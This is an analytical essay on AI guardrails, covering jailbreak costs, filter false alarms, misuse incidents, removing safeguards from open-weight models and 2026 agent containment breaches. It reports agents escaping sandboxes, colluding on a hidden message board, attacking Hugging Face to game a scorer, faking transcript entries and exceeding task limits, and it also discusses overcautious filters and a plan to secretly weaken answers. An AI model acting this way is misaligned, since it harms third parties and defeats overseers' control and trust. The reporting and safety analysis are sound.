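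FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated costs in money instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions in July. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. Still, such a wide gap between products on sale at the same time suggests that Grok and Gemini could have been made harder to break with methods their competitors already used.

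Seven hours, or even $14,000, is little to a state-backed group. It is a real obstacle to a lone amateur, but only until someone shares a jailbreak. The amount of protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks new attacks.

### Rare misuse and repeated attempts

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

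harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flagged request in a hundred is harmful, so a developer can't sensibly close an account over a single flag. At two minutes each, reviewing all the flagged requests would take one person about 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

The five harmful requests that got through are only part of the problem, because a blocked user can try again. Suppose a better system lets each harmful attempt through only 1% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

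1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this, while one who keeps repeating an idea that the filter recognises will do worse.

Monitoring accounts helps by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, the user's chance of success within five attempts is about 5%. A 50% chance takes 69 attempts, or about 14 accounts, and identity checks make each new account harder to get.

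Repeated flags are also much better evidence of misuse than single ones, although false alarms don't occur at random. If they did, fewer than one in ten million harmless users who sent 100 requests would get five or more. In practice, a security researcher who asks about software flaws all day may set off the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason, and the account will look much like an attacker's.

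### Three failures in use

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage against about 30 organisations. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Many of the requests looked like routine security work on their own, so guardrails that check each request separately were poorly suited to stopping them.

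Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected. Its monitoring caught the activity, but only after the attackers had got into some of their targets. Most of what is publicly known comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

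Grok, the chatbot that xAI offers on the social network X, failed in a different way around New Year 2026, when people used it to undress real people in photographs. The problem appears to have been a missing guardrail more than a broken one. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. An AI model estimated the ages, so the 2% figure is rough.

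Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It was examining, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before significantly changing its service and had taken appropriate steps to keep illegal images from users. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

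By mid-January X had announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to stop users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal, although a user could get round this with a VPN, software that hides a person's location (Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates about its own investigation in October.

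X changed its guardrails within about ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any ruling. That is faster than anything the AI laws have achieved, and Ofcom was using a law about online platforms. But the change can't be credited to Ofcom alone, because the prime minister had called the tool "disgusting and shameful" and the government had announced plans to make generating such images illegal.

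The third case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw three days later. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A script that the programmer Simon Willison was running to query the model every minute lost access that evening (Willison (2026)). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

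Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, including competitors' models, so others can check. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the suspension cut off customers' access for nearly three weeks with little gain in safety.

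The government and the company had no common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it supports, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added capability counts most, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if existing tools can do as much.

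By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score zero for added capability. But the baseline rises as other models improve, so a given jailbreak could score lower in 2028 even if it did just as much harm.

### What legitimate users pay

After the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had what Anthropic calls a safety margin, meaning the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier release.

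The safeguards affected biologists most. At launch, the system diverted almost all their queries away from Fable 5. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 could then help people with laboratory results or symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

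Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. That is a reasonable defence of the launch, because programmers got the model sooner and biologists were no worse off than they would have been with a delay. The defence weakens with time, because a scientist who still can't use the best available model in the autumn is missing access that a better filter or an identity check could provide. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

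An average false-alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread among users. In the example with 10 million requests, suppose security researchers send 1% of the traffic and receive half the false alarms. The filter then flags 5% of their harmless requests, 50 times the overall rate. Security researchers find and fix the flaws that attackers use, so a filter that drives them away can weaken security elsewhere, even if it blocks some attacks itself.

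Fable 5.1 reduced this burden. Anthropic reports that its newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users can now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits. Some of the improvement therefore came from allowing more requests, which also lets attackers use the model to find vulnerabilities. Whether the change helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can turn them into exploits without the model's help.

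When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also planned to make the model less effective for certain AI development work without telling users or switching them to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it backed down within a day or so, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

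Secretly weakening an answer instead of visibly refusing can make it harder for attackers to find and probe the guardrail's boundary, but it can also harm legitimate users. A harmless user who sees a refusal can appeal, apply for verified access or use another tool, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it and can't report the false alarm.

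## What guardrails can do once a model's weights are public

When Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access the same evening. The publisher of an open-weight model can't cut off access like this, because the model runs on other people's computers.

Classifiers and account monitoring are part of the hosting service. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model may add its own filters, but a user who dislikes them can switch to another host or run the model privately.

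Refusal training remains in the weights when they are released, but it is easy to undo. It leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a little more training can make the model answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a few hundred training steps restored a suppressed ability at negligible cost.

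Some open models have few refusals to remove in the first place. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers with exploits and attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

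### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by counting back to the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

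AISI measured only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
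| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The general estimate of four months may be too low. It rises to six months if the open model's score must exceed the older model's, and it leaves out closed models that developers never released. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months.

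It isn't clear that the gap in hacking ability is still closing. By AISI's figures it narrowed between 2025 and 2026, but AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

### What a few months of delay are worth

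A guardrail on a hosted model keeps an ability from attackers only until an open model offers the same ability without the guardrail. On these estimates, that takes between four and ten months. Attackers who can jailbreak the hosted model don't have to wait. Still, closed models keep gaining new abilities, so there are always recent ones for the guardrail to restrict.

Defenders can use the delay if they have access to the guarded model. They can use it to find flaws in their own software, fix them and distribute the fixes before attackers have an equally capable tool. Suppose the delay is 120 days and a hospital takes 60 days to install an update. Its software supplier then has 60 days to find the flaw, fix it and ship the update. If the hospital takes 180 days, the delay is too short to protect it.

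Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers would therefore gain a lot by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

Attackers with an open model can also attempt an attack as often as they can afford to. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

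A lag of a few months probably helps defenders less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a company can repair software in days or weeks, while developing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the lag. AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities, and Epoch AI's general index doesn't measure help with weapons, so neither estimate can be used to work out how long a biological safeguard on a hosted model would hold attackers back.

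### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A publisher can make a safeguard harder to remove by keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version, used in the final stage, had a classifier keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

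The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that uses fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this four-option test, they built harder versions. In one, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

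The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text also removed some of the safeguards added after training, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard that was added after training.

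O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100. That price applies only if the attacker already has suitable text. WMDP's questions and data cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Expertise and data may therefore be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

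Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, which limits how much the model adds.

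Later work has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

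An attacker could reverse this with less than 7,000 times as much computation, because retraining can concentrate on the missing subject. In that test, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model whose developers had tried to erase the knowledge after training, which is a weak safeguard.

The results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. Such models can predict how a mutation changes a protein, which is useful in medicine and potentially in designing a pathogen. In the largest model, leaving out the viral data lowered the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins.

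Most of that loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the average loss across all viruses is a poor guide to the loss for any particular one. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for about $80 at most. An attacker could easily obtain those proteins, whereas the difficulty of obtaining the missing data might protect a filtered language model.

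Filtering is also likely to help less with hacking than with biology. Bengio and colleagues report that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, so removing everything relevant to it would probably ruin the model for programmers. Yet government testers have already found open models helping with hacking attacks.

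### The last decision before release

Since nobody can recall copies of public weights, a law has to bind the publisher before release. The EU's AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but Article 53(2) withdraws the exemption if the model has systemic risk. Its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a closed model, including risk mitigation.

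A publisher that relied on refusal training would struggle to show that it had mitigated a serious risk, because anyone competent who downloaded the model could remove the safeguard. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the duty to mitigate might in practice mean not publishing the weights. This isn't explicit in the Act, and the Commission has not announced a case that would settle the question.

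The compute threshold may also miss capable open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index. The Commission could still designate such a model, but that would do little good unless it acted before the release. California's law would not cover the model.

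After release, the Commission could order the publisher to take a model down, but existing copies would keep working. Someone who strips out the safeguards would usually not become a provider, because the Commission's guidelines normally treat a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used far less than a thousandth of the original compute.

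The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

This leaves pre-release tests as the last point at which a finding can change the outcome. Testers should examine the model as a capable attacker would use it, with its refusals removed and after retraining on relevant data. Even then, they can't test it with the better software that people will build around it over the next few years. The developer of a hosted model can add a new filter in response to a missed danger, so it can tolerate more mistakes than a publisher of weights can.

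At present, government tests can come too late to inform the decision to publish a model's weights. AISI said it would test Kimi K3 once its weights were public, when the findings could still warn defenders. A publisher could leave time for outside tests by offering the model through its own servers for a few months before releasing the weights, which would also reveal some of the ways people misuse it.

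### The case for open release

An open model can run on an organisation's own machines, so a hospital or a bank doesn't have to send its data to the developer. The organisation can adapt the model, and nobody can change or withdraw it without warning. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 had no such assurance. Users of open models have it because the developer can't recall published weights, which also makes a dangerous release irreversible.

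Open weights also help researchers, because some safety research requires access to them. AISI says this includes work by its own Model Transparency team. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how filtering changes them internally. The cost of AISI's test runs suggests that open models also put downward pressure on prices, and they give customers an alternative to the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

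Advocates also argue that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has an interest in the question, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

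Papadatos's objection is persuasive for organisations that are slow to update, which are often the ones that ransomware gangs attack. But keeping weights closed doesn't make a hospital update faster, and it can leave a small security team needing a company's approval to use a helpful tool. An open model helps defenders most when they can act on what it finds and can't get a better closed model.

Much of the disagreement could depend on what a particular release adds. If downloaders can already get an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk and still brings some competition. The danger is greatest when a model would give the public a harmful ability that no open model yet offers. This comparison can mislead if publishers always compare a new model with the latest release, because a series of small steps could lead to a model that none of them would have published all at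 once.

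## Containing autonomous agents, and the breaches of 2026

The filters on a hosted chatbot check text. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task through tools such as a browser or a command line, so it also acts on other computers, sometimes for days. Each command may look harmless on its own, and the agent may do serious damage before anyone sees the pattern. Developers therefore rely more on limiting what an agent can reach and watching what it does.

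### Four guardrails for an agent

Containment means isolating an agent from systems it isn't authorized to reach. Developers usually run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a virtual computer separated from the rest of the company's network, and block or restrict its internet access. They can also limit the agent's permissions. For example, an agent that only needs to read a database shouldn't have a password that lets it delete records.

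Monitoring software records the agent's actions and its chain of thought. A second model can search those records for signs of trouble and alert staff. Someone then needs the authority to stop the run and a working switch to do it.

People can't check every step. An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in eight hours, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 48 hours. Staff see only what the monitor flags, so they have to deal with large numbers of false alarms, as the operators of content filters do.

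Several barriers are better than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time will both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. If a single fault can open both, they could fail together as often as one time in 100.

Containment matters most during tests of dangerous abilities. Testers switch off a model's classifiers to measure its full abilities, so it has fewer guardrails than the version customers use.

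### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running such a test, the ExploitGym benchmark, in the summer of 2026. In it, a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Most of the agents later involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and which it never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without its classifiers.

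The trouble had started in May, during training. An agent that lacked a file left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it, and more agents began to leave messages there. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around then, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not learn how significant these events were.

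On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the service crashed under the agents' heavy use. While restoring it, responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it. They revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

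By the next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, although they were all meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

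The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July because agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both investigations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

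### Why the agents attacked

The agents involved mostly had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

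OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues explain the attack somewhat differently. Many agents had already worked out the right flag by cheating, but assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so they could make a cheated answer look genuine. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

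In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as unethical or outside the task. But of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, and only a few refused. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Training a model to recognise a boundary is evidently not enough if a message from another agent can lead it to cross that boundary.

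### What each tool contributed

The benchmark prompted the attack. A faulty question usually makes a score less accurate, but an impossible one can also lead a persistent agent to look for a way around the test. OpenAI could remove the 198 unsolved tasks, but some may only be very hard, and solving those would reveal a new ability. It would be better to let agents report broken tasks and reward them for stopping. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report such tasks and stop.

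Containment failed partly because it depended so heavily on one service, which was supposed to let agents get software without reaching the internet or contacting one another. After agents misused the service, they could do both.

OpenAI already had software that checked models' chains of thought in many training runs, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence for monitoring because OpenAI improved the software after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour. An alert had also reached staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if someone had then stopped it.

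OpenAI also reports that agents in ExploitGym became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that OpenAI could have kept some guardrails on. Telling an agent to stay within its task need not hide its hacking ability, whereas a classifier that blocks hacking would. But a hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven attackers, and a single agent started the July message board.

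The Commission's questions and California's lawsuit came months after the attack. SB 53 was in force at the time, but it sets no standard for a sandbox and doesn't require a company to stop a test after an alert. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, covers models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

General hacking laws may also fit the case badly. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a site, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. He isn't a lawyer, and his point concerns criminal intent, which California does not have to prove to sue over unfair business practices.

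In the first weeks, public pressure did more than legal pressure to get information out. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives also demanded details, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, five weeks after its first disclosure.

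### Misconfiguration and model behaviour

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also had breaches in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The AI Security Institute described its incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had deliberately given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access against real systems and people.

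OpenAI had another incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

| Incident | What people had set up | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
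| **OpenAI, July** | Sandboxes that relied on a shared service with unknown flaws; some impossible tasks | Communicated without permission and attacked Hugging Face |
| **Anthropic, disclosed in July** | Misconfigured evaluations | Broke into three organisations |
| **AI Security Institute, disclosed in August** | Deliberate internet access | Acted against real systems and people |
| **OpenAI, September** | A configuration error | Used the error to reach the internet |

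A misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach outside systems, but not why it attacked them. Engineers can often correct a network setting within days, but if a model tends to exceed its task, the developer has to retrain it and will find it hard to show that the retraining worked. The institute's case is the clearest evidence of a behavioural problem, since its agents already had permission to use the internet.

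The number of breaches a company reports depends on how many agents it runs, how long they work and how thoroughly it searches its records, so these incidents don't show which company has the worst models. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity widely since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, but it would have had fewer incidents to report if it had searched less.

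Simulation avoids some of these problems, because testers can give different models the same opportunity without endangering anyone. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

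Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, but the institute counted only completed attacks, and a weaker model could have attempted just as many and failed more often. In OpenAI's test of cheating on hacking tasks, described earlier, Astra cheated much less than Sol. The two results are compatible if Astra exceeds its limits less often in some settings but succeeds more often when it does. The 29.2% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, because their requests pass through the classifiers.

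### What developers changed

OpenAI first responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning in August. After the September incident it again paused training of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without access to the live internet. Agents that need to practise browsing use stored web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". OpenAI says the live internet is unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

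OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws. Finding them in a planned exercise is much better than learning of them through another company's disclosure, but the environment still had several flaws just after OpenAI had strengthened it.

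OpenAI now monitors the chain of thought in all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something serious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause within about an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but it may not be fast enough for later models. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown.

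The rule about pausing may be the most valuable of these changes. On 27 June, the staff could let the run continue because nothing they had seen convinced them it was dangerous. Under the new rule, they would need to show the alert was false. The rule will sometimes stop harmless experiments, so it will be hardest to follow when an expensive training run is behind schedule.

The AI Security Institute made similar changes. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluations at the end of September. Pausing was probably easier for the institute because it is a government body with no product to release.

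### Safety cases before a large training run

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why its system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using it for decisions about developing models, including training, as well as releasing them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

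For a large training run, the main claim might be that the agents won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer would break this into smaller claims that it can test:

- The agents can't reach the internet, as shown by repeated attempts to break out.
- If one does, a monitor will notice, as shown by staged escapes that the monitor's designers didn't know about in advance.
- Staff will then stop the run within an hour, as shown by timed drills.

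A good safety case also states what would prove it wrong. OpenAI had tested its sandboxes before July, so a safety case written in June might well have passed. But on 5 July responders learned that agents had taken control of a shared service, which would have disproved the claim that the agents were contained. If OpenAI had been required to keep evaluations stopped until someone fixed the safety case, it could not have resumed them two days later.

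The developer writes the safety case and also wants the run to go ahead, which makes the case less reliable. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, with oversight from a board committee, but both are part of OpenAI's own governance. A law could require a safety case without prescribing how to build a sandbox, much as SB 53 requires a framework. An outside reviewer would need the power to reject weak cases, or companies could satisfy the law with vague claims.

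### What outsiders can verify

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in depth and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full chains of thought, but they couldn't run the main model. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though Sol was one of the two models in the attack. They found no case of Sol lying about the evidence, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

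OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what happened on 27 June and why staff let the evaluation continue.

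Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the examples they found were small tests. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may concern different records. To check them, an outside reviewer would need to compare the transcripts with logs that the agents couldn't reach.

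A separate pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, placed one researcher from METR and one from Redwood inside OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. They found several vulnerabilities. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported their estimate that, as of 21 July, 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

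OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups of external evaluators haven't verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers and perhaps future models. But a regulator could read the full report in confidence and check the fixes.

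A training pause is even harder for outsiders to confirm. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. No outside body has confirmed when the pause began and ended, or which runs it covered.

The best independent evidence about the July attack came from Hugging Face, which had its own logs and had published its disclosure before OpenAI's investigation began. Victims can provide such evidence only if they notice the attack. When an agent stays inside the developer's network, as OpenAI's did for most of May and June, the developer holds all the records.

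## What a fair comparison of the three tools requires

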